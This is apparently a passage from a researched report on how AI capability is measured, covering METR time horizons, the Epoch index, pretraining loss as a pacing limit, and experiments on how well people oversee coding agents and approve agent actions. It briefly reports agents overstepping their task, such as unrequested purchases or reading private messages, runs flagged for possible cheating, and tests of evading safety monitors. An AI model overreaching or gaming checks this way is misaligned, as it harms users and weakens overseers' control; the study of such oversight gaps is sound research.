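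METR later recalculated the results without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. The horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while other models' 50% horizons generally changed by 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from a few public tasks on optimizing machine-learning code, at which Opus 4.6 was much better than its predecessor. Anthropic said that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR considers the scores legitimate and suspects that the drop reflects how sensitive results are to a few tasks.

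In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian described the chart as still ending with that model in October, and the next update came on 20 November. If delay is one measure of whether evaluation keeps pace, the best-known capability test was falling behind. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would have more than tripled between the May measurement and the November update.

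Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published that update for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, says METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

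The longer tasks extend the scale, but the difficulty of many of them was presumably estimated, as it was for most of the long tasks in version 1.1, so a working week is best read as an order-of-magnitude figure.

The models did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Press accounts differ on whether any design came close, so it is safer to conclude only that the models did poorly. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative evaluations, said the models' shortfall on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

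A plausible cause of the gap between the two kinds of task is that developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check success. Tasks that a program can check are also convenient for benchmarks. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on tasks with harder-to-check answers may not have sped up as much. In a note for METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors concludes that any task a program can grade can also be used for training. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, evaluators would have to build more realistic tasks than AI companies build for training, which is hard.

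### What longer tasks cost

METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task, about a month's work, costs at least $8,000. At the usual four attempts per task, replacing the 31 long tasks with month-long ones would cost about $1 million. Some of that money would go to failed attempts, which don't count towards the baseline.

Finding programmers may be harder than paying them. Lee doubts that METR could recruit enough experienced programmers for tasks that take several weeks, because many would have to leave their jobs. Those willing to do so may be unusually slow or unusually able, which would shift every time horizon that depends on their baseline.

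Running the agents takes time too. For version 1.1, METR describes about 1,000 runs per model, with six attempts at each task. These should finish in about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people review the runs that software or staff have flagged as possible cheating.

If an agent works four times as fast as a person, a month-long task of 160 working hours would take it 40 hours, and six attempts at each of 31 such tasks would take 7,440 machine-hours. If each of those hours cost $50 in computing, the same as METR pays a person, the runs would cost about $370,000. That is less than the human baselines would cost, but METR would time people only once and would have to pay for the runs again with every new model. Running the attempts side by side would save time, but a crash near the end of a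 run would waste almost two days.

Measuring high reliability costs even more. According to METR, evaluators would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length to measure a 99% horizon. Timing one person on each of 300 forty-hour tasks would cost at least $600,000 for a single band. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be free of errors, which rules out a benchmark with MMLU's error rate. If one task in fifty had a broken grader, even a perfect model would score 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

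### How the curve changes the answer

The logistic curve predicts success on very short tasks with high confidence, so when a strong model fails an easy task, the fit flattens the whole curve to allow for the failure. A flatter curve can give the model a longer 50% horizon. METR tested this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

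METR then tried a range of other curves. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of these results stay inside the published intervals, but mainly because the intervals are wide. A simpler version that gives all models the same slope made the best predictions on held-out tasks. The original curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the data separately. The 80% horizon is therefore partly a by-product of fitting the rest of the data, and it can drop when a model improves on very hard tasks.

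By contrast, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones pull the horizon down more than the easy ones push it up. If METR's alternative curves can double the figure and Moss's correction divides it by ten, the plausible answers cover a factor of twenty, so an 80% horizon means little unless it is reported with the method used to calculate it.

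METR's model assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, question this assumption. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve, and estimated task difficulty and AI models' ability together, as designers of school exams do for questions and pupils. Their data covered 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

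The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. On average, tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. So a model needed to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both jumps are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. The correction matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the old and new fits are almost the same.

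Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their estimates of each model's ability directly, without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, the points were almost identical to METR's, so METR's chart may be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they worry about extending the scale beyond the 30 hours that the old suite covered, because difficulty may not keep rising evenly with time. A small improvement would appear as a fourfold increase if month-long tasks are hardly harder for AI than week-long ones, while a major advance could barely show if they are much harder.

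Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, goes further, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, so claims about exponential progress or a slowdown depend on the measure. This holds for the word "exponential", which describes the growth in minutes, but we can still observe that a model now finishes tasks that no model could finish a year earlier.

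### Errors in the human times

The human baselines are noisy. METR finds that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be those that someone overestimated or a tester did slowly, so they are probably shorter than they look. METR's attempt to correct for this lowered the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, with a plausible range from no change to a 60% reduction.

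Discarding failed attempts has the opposite effect, lowering the estimated time horizons. If a tester gives up after six hours, the task may take longer than that, but METR discards the attempt because people often fail for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis from late November, put the failures back in, and horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

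If METR's testers all take twice as long as they should, every task looks twice as long and every horizon doubles, but the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same, and so does the doubling time. An error changes the doubling time only if its relative size varies with task length. Suppose one model has a horizon of one hour and another, a year later, has a horizon of eight hours. The horizon has doubled three times in twelve months, or once every four months. If METR has the short tasks right but has overestimated the long ones by a factor of two, the second horizon is actually four hours, and the doubling time is six months.

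The same error matters less over a longer period. Going from GPT-2's two seconds to GPT-5's three hours takes more than twelve doublings, and a factor-of-two error at the top removes only one of them. The long-run trend is therefore much safer than claims about a recent acceleration. In a note on the method's limits, the METR author relays this concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks lack human baselines, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler identifies a related possible bias that the public data can't confirm or rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to abler testers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with those for the easy tasks, and the doubling time could change.

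### Which claims the series can carry

The series supports the claim that models complete much longer software tasks than they did a few years ago, and that the length has doubled every few months. The estimate of seven months for 2019 to 2025 has changed little when the tasks, the curve or the human times were changed. The doubling time has probably been shorter recently, since both versions of the suite that METR compared show this, but its exact value depends more on the choice of tasks than the seven-month estimate does. The November suite alone does not justify extending a doubling time of 3.6 months for years.

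Some analysts have doubted that the growth is exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) refitted METR's original data with curves that can level off and found a plateau plausible. METR rejects such curves because their early part looks just like exponential growth, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different ceilings. Later measurements are evidence against a plateau. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with about a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. The November horizon of a working week is already around 40 hours. In April, Lee extended the older trend and expected week-long tasks in 2027.

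The measured speed of the trend also depends on the 50% success threshold. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead compares models with METR's human testers, whose success rates fall as tasks get longer, and estimates the task length up to which a model is more reliable than a person. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The same runs could therefore lead to very different forecasts of when AI will match people on long projects.

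Small differences between models mean little. The METR author thinks it makes no sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, because the uncertainty intervals extend by a factor of two or more in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, but the ranking of models with similar results is still mostly noise.

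The horizons also don't carry over to other kinds of work. When METR applied the method elsewhere, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived screens badly. In some areas, the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier METR research that found this for questions about videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues with a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A long horizon on software is therefore almost no evidence of whether the billing assistant will read a tariff correctly.

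The coding agents are much closer to what METR tests, but the software company still can't tell from the chart whether an agent would complete its four-day migration. METR's testers are new to each task. A job that takes them forty hours might take an engineer who knows the payment system ten, so the company's own time estimates aren't comparable with METR's. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and mostly with an automatic check at the end, and METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole. Even if the migration matched METR's tasks perfectly, an agent with a 50% horizon of a working week would fail at it about half the time.

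## What replaces a test that has run out

Evaluators can always write harder tests, but METR's experience shows that these are expensive to produce and soon become too easy as well. Evaluators have therefore turned to measures that might stay useful for longer. They combine many tests into one index, measure how well a model predicts text, ask experts to grade real work, or rely on the judgment of people with inside access.

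### Many tests on one scale

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model. This offers a way around the problem Lee raised, that scores on MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam can't be compared directly.

The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets one ability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which determines how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

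score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model therefore scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability.

Suppose there are two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both with a slope of 0.1. An old model takes only the easy benchmark and scores 50%. A newer model takes both and scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. The newest model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 88%. With this slope, going from 50% to 88% takes 20 points of ability, so each model is 20 points above the one before. The newest model is therefore 40 points above the old one, although they have no test in common. If the old model's ability is 130, the other two have 150 and 170. The formula also predicts that the newest model would score 98% on the easy benchmark, which anyone can check by running it.

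Test scores alone don't determine where the scale starts or how big a point is, so Epoch AI defines Claude 3.5 Sonnet as 130 and GPT-5 as 150, much as the Celsius scale fixes the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI put the best model of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, at 154. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports 161 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. The best score thus rose 20 points in a year, while the 20-point rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 took nearly 14 months.

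The index can stay useful after any one benchmark runs out, but it still needs some that the best models fail. In the example, a rise from 50% to 51% on the hard benchmark corresponds to 0.4 points of ability, and a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 7. Near the top, a few faulty questions can therefore change the ability estimate more than a real improvement does. Epoch AI reduces the effect of such errors by fitting many benchmarks together, but fewer hard ones are left. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (cybersecurity).

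Epoch AI's figures for December 2025 already showed slight signs of this ceiling. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro extended 2.5 points below the estimate and 4.4 above it, compared with about 10 below and 2 above for the first GPT-4o. For the strongest models, the uncertainty is greater above the estimate than below it, as it is for METR's time horizons.

The size of a point on the index is also partly a matter of choice. Lewis argues that no capability measure has equal steps, and compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain as a rise from 85 to 100. This affects claims about acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and cited a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in METR's time horizons as consistent with this finding. Lewis replies that developers and test designers choose benchmarks with current models in mind,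 so both series could share an error.

The ECI is cheap to produce because it reuses results that others have paid for. It is also broad, which makes it a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job. It could help the software company choose a model for its coding agents, but the telephone company would learn almost nothing from it about whether the billing assistant will quote the right tariff.

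### How well a model predicts text

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. In post-training, which now relies heavily on reinforcement learning, it learns to reason, write code and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures the result of pretraining alone. A tester gives the pretrained model text it has never seen, records the probability it assigned to each correct next token, and averages the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

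*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that this number tracks the source of AI progress. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees most other techniques as ways to harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. He published OpenAI's own losses to support a shared measure, although this shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

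OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, the loss would take about five or six months to fall from 0.76 to that range.

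Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's concern that the bend in the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text, and that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which can shift the loss by itself. Ord also objected that newer models train more on code, so a test made of code could exaggerate their progress.

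Pretraining loss is an attractive measure because a computer can calculate it without graders or human baselines, before post-training begins, and it has no maximum score for models to cluster near. But loss can't fall below some floor, because even a perfect reader couldn't predict all text, and nobody knows how low that floor is. Evaluators also learn what a given loss means only in hindsight. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

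### Pachocki's limit and Kaplan's reply

Pachocki's proposal would tie the pace of AI to the quality of oversight. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki himself named four difficulties, which *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists as comparison between companies, distance from evaluations that anyone can act on, progress outside pretraining, and the unknown floor.

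Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve as well. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. According to press accounts of his essay, these are that loss doesn't capture what post-training adds, that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems.

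Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists these models' losses next to their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

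A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. Loss is therefore useful as a warning of capability, but it gives only weak assurance that a model can't do more, which is what a safety limit needs.

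These examples all come from 2024 and early 2025, though, when OpenAI's loss hardly moved and post-training produced nearly all the gains. They show that loss is an incomplete measure, as Pachocki had already conceded, but they are weaker evidence about 2026, when loss fell quickly and the best ECI scores rose quickly too.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. He took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download and predicted their ECI scores from the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall. A cap would therefore cut the speed of progress by about half at most. The choice of test text made little difference, which weakens Ord's objection about code. But 19 models are a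 small sample, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Under a real cap, companies would also move people and computing power into post-training, so past trends may understate how much progress would continue.

Companies could also make the number understate a model's ability. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Anyone would notice that trick, but catching subtler versions would require technical auditors who can read the training code and data. Some cases would be unclear, such as when a company trains its models on an objective other than predicting the next token. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies could discover training methods during a pause and save them, which could produce a sudden jump once the limit is lifted.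 They still support the proposal because even a flawed limit gives people more time, and others can amend it.

Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than the headlines suggest, since Kaplan supports sharing loss data and Pachocki never wanted to use loss alone. Kaplan would replace a single cap with three other measures: a score after post-training, such as the ECI; direct tests of whether models can evade safety monitors; and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have outside auditors work within the companies. This plan covers more of what matters, but each part is harder to measure than loss. The ECI needs a steady supply of new benchmarks, and even evaluators with inside access struggle to estimate the speed-up.

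### Real work, graded by hand

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work and published the results on 17 November 2026 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* People graded the output against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

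The graders also learned why the models fell short, which an index score doesn't show. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They did better at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. These tasks are a narrow sample because they come from one organisation, and a research group probably has more open-ended work than most employers. But a 17-point gap between two models with the same index score is unlikely to be due to chance unless the grades are very noisy, and it would matter to a buyer.

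OpenAI and Google have a much larger supply of real work, and both have published data on how well their models handle it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares those data with the time horizons that benchmarks suggest. He converts a model's ECI score into a METR-style horizon and compares it with the company's own figure, both at 80% success. The converted horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available anywhere on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

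Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. He blames the gap on benchmarks' bias towards tasks that a program can mark.

The direction of this claim is credible. Kinniment and colleagues, whose update for METR appeared the day before Naam's essay, also found that models did much worse on open-ended tasks. The size of the gap is much less certain. Part of it comes from using the best model anywhere for comparison instead of each company's own, which makes the ratios about four times larger. The benchmark figures are also converted from an index, the ECI, rather than measured directly, and one objection Naam answers is that the ECI may be the wrong index to use.

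The 80% threshold adds to the doubt. If Moss is right that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, a ratio of 33 falls to about 3, even before accounting for differences between real work and benchmark tasks.

Naam's critics also suggest that some of the companies' internal tasks were impossible. Suppose 15% of them were, perhaps because the request made no sense or the data didn't exist. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, a model would then have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. With METR's curve and a slope of 1, the 94% horizon is a quarter of the 80% horizon, so the impossible tasks would make the model's horizon look that much shorter. Employees do hand out impossible tasks, and recognising them is useful, but METR screens its tasks, so its horizon and the companies' would measure different things.

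Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not released comparable figures. Naam calls on it to do so.

The manager of the software company's coding agents can ignore the factor of 33 and rely on the simpler finding that benchmark horizons are too optimistic for everyday work. If 12 minutes is even roughly right for that company, its agents will reach an 80% success rate on very few long jobs without help.

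### Asking people who can see inside

No benchmark directly measures how much AI is speeding up AI research, so METR sent staff to Anthropic to assess it for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

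METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this conclusion to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

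Much of this judgment depends on Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR found that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

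METR then had to guess how much of the acceleration came from AI rather than from things like more staff or computing power. It guessed that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its original level.

This matters because Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles its pace of progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks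 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. With estimates that range from 1.3 to 3, nobody can tell whether a company has just passed 2, so a threshold on such a measure needs a rule for what happens while the answer is unclear.

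Readers outside Anthropic can't redo the analysis. The company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects such an acceleration. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a description of how to speed up AI research would help others do it, but the same reason would apply to almost any strong evidence on the subject.

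### When a survey replaces the test

A company can gather judgments much faster by asking its own staff. Anthropic has reported such judgments in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks at release. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), it described its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation and reported heavy users' estimates of how much the model sped up their work. The median estimate was 2x and the mean was above 3x, so a few people must have given very high figures.

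The survey was more important in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Most of the automated tests could no longer rule out that the model could do a junior researcher's job, so Anthropic relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. By the same calculation as for a clean test, up to 17% of staff could still think that it could, assuming the 16 were a random sample.

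METR (2026) reviewed a similar argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR found that the staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could replace a researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including the survey itself.

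People are also bad at judging their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Tools have improved greatly since then, and people could now either overestimate or underestimate their speedup. A survey can't show which, so it is weak evidence for ruling out a dangerous ability. It is more useful as an alarm, because a sudden change in the answers to the same questions would be worth investigating even if every answer were off by a factor of two.

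### How the replacements compare

| Measure | Ceiling | Cost | Speed | Ease of distortion | Relevance to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index | Rises only while hard benchmarks remain | Low, if others run the tests | Days to weeks | Developers can train towards the benchmarks | Shows general ability, not a particular danger |
| Pretraining loss | An unknown floor | Very low | Before post-training starts | Easy without auditors | Early warning, but blind to post-training |
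| Graded real work | The graders' own ability to judge | High for long tasks | Weeks or more | Hard if tasks stay private, though graders can be biased | High for the kind of work tested |
| Assessment with inside access | No fixed limit, but only as good as the evidence | About half a person-year at Anthropic | Months | The company controls access and redactions | High, because assessors can ask about the risk itself |
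| Staff survey | None, but answers may stop tracking reality | Very low | Days | Easy, through wording and choice of staff | High on paper, weak in practice |

The entries for cost and speed are rough and depend on the system. The telephone company's accounts department can grade 300 of the billing assistant's answers in five hours, at a minute each. If an engineer at the software company needs a week to be confident in one database migration, checking ten takes ten engineer-weeks for each new model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.2 came out about five months apart, and the company would have to test other developers' models as well.

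Some of these measures also depend on the same index. Kaplan's case against a loss limit, Naam's comparison with real work and METR's estimate for Anthropic all use the ECI or a version of it, so all three lose precision if its benchmarks wear out. Graded real work doesn't depend on those benchmarks, so it is the best check on the others, but human grading is slow. AI graders would be faster, though in Epoch AI's test the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

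## Experiments on people and AI models as reviewers

In experiments, people who supervise AI agents miss a large share of ordinary mistakes, even when no system is trying to mislead them. AI reviewers do well in some tests and very badly in others, depending largely on what they are looking for and how much text they read at once.

### People checking an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a blatant defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect that broke a stated requirement but passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

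Participants readily found the blatant defects but fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required checks, but the extra work often could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge doesn't reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund does, because the balance should be zero. Across all tasks, people produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases. In five of those they misread it, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

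Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to the share fixed. Less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident, which is worrying because agents let beginners produce code they can't assess. One participant understood what the program should output but not all of the code, and accepted the code once the tests passed.

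People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference is the time it takes to repair code. Still, a company that halves its reviewers' time should expect them to miss more. A four-day database migration also contains far more code than the single functions in this experiment.

### Attention after a run of successes

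Dissanayake and colleagues connect these lapses to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge pointed out that automation turns operators into supervisors, which takes away the practice they need when the machine fails. Later researchers found that people also watch a reliable system less closely and lose track of its state. When a rare fault occurs, the supervisor is therefore out of practice and has had no recent reason to watch closely.

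The coding experiment gives this some support. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the lower figure, so it is suggestive at best.

Two thirds of the tasks in the experiment contained a defect, a far higher share than reviewers see at work. If attention fades when nothing goes wrong, 39% may be too high for everyday review. But the participants' answers had no consequences, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort. An engineer responsible for a payment system has more reason to look closely, so the figure could also be too low.

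Feedback may help reviewers fix more silent defects. After participants saw their results halfway through, the share they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They recognised more of the defects, though they didn't check more often. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain. A company that plants errors to measure its reviewers could perhaps also train them by telling them what they missed.

### Approving an agent's requests

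In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. In another group, a language model let some actions through and passed the rest on to the user. A third group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action.

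| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The screening model passed all seven unrequested actions on to the user, so a person approved every one that went unblocked in that group. These people saw ten requests, seven of which they should have refused, and they approved 46% of those seven. People who saw all 18 requests approved 40% of the unrequested actions. People were not more careful when they saw fewer requests and a higher share of them were bad.

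The standing rules worked worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan added some people to this group after random assignment ended, which slightly weakens the comparison.

Some of the approvals are defensible. At least 84% of the people who saw a call to the airport to confirm a flight approved it, and many travellers would welcome such a call. Reviewers also disagree about risk in general. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), agreement between reviewers of 125 agent actions had a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Part of any measured error rate therefore comes from disagreement about what counts as an error.

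People make better decisions when they see more information, but they take longer. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge twelve requests each. With a short description, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds. With the user's instructions and the full history, they approved 33% and took 39 seconds. An attacker had caused the unsafe requests, so the error rates don't carry over to honest mistakes, but the effect of showing more information probably does.

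That extra time is hard to justify when an agent constantly asks for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links automatic approval to 80 of 290 user reports. Some users turn it on because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session.

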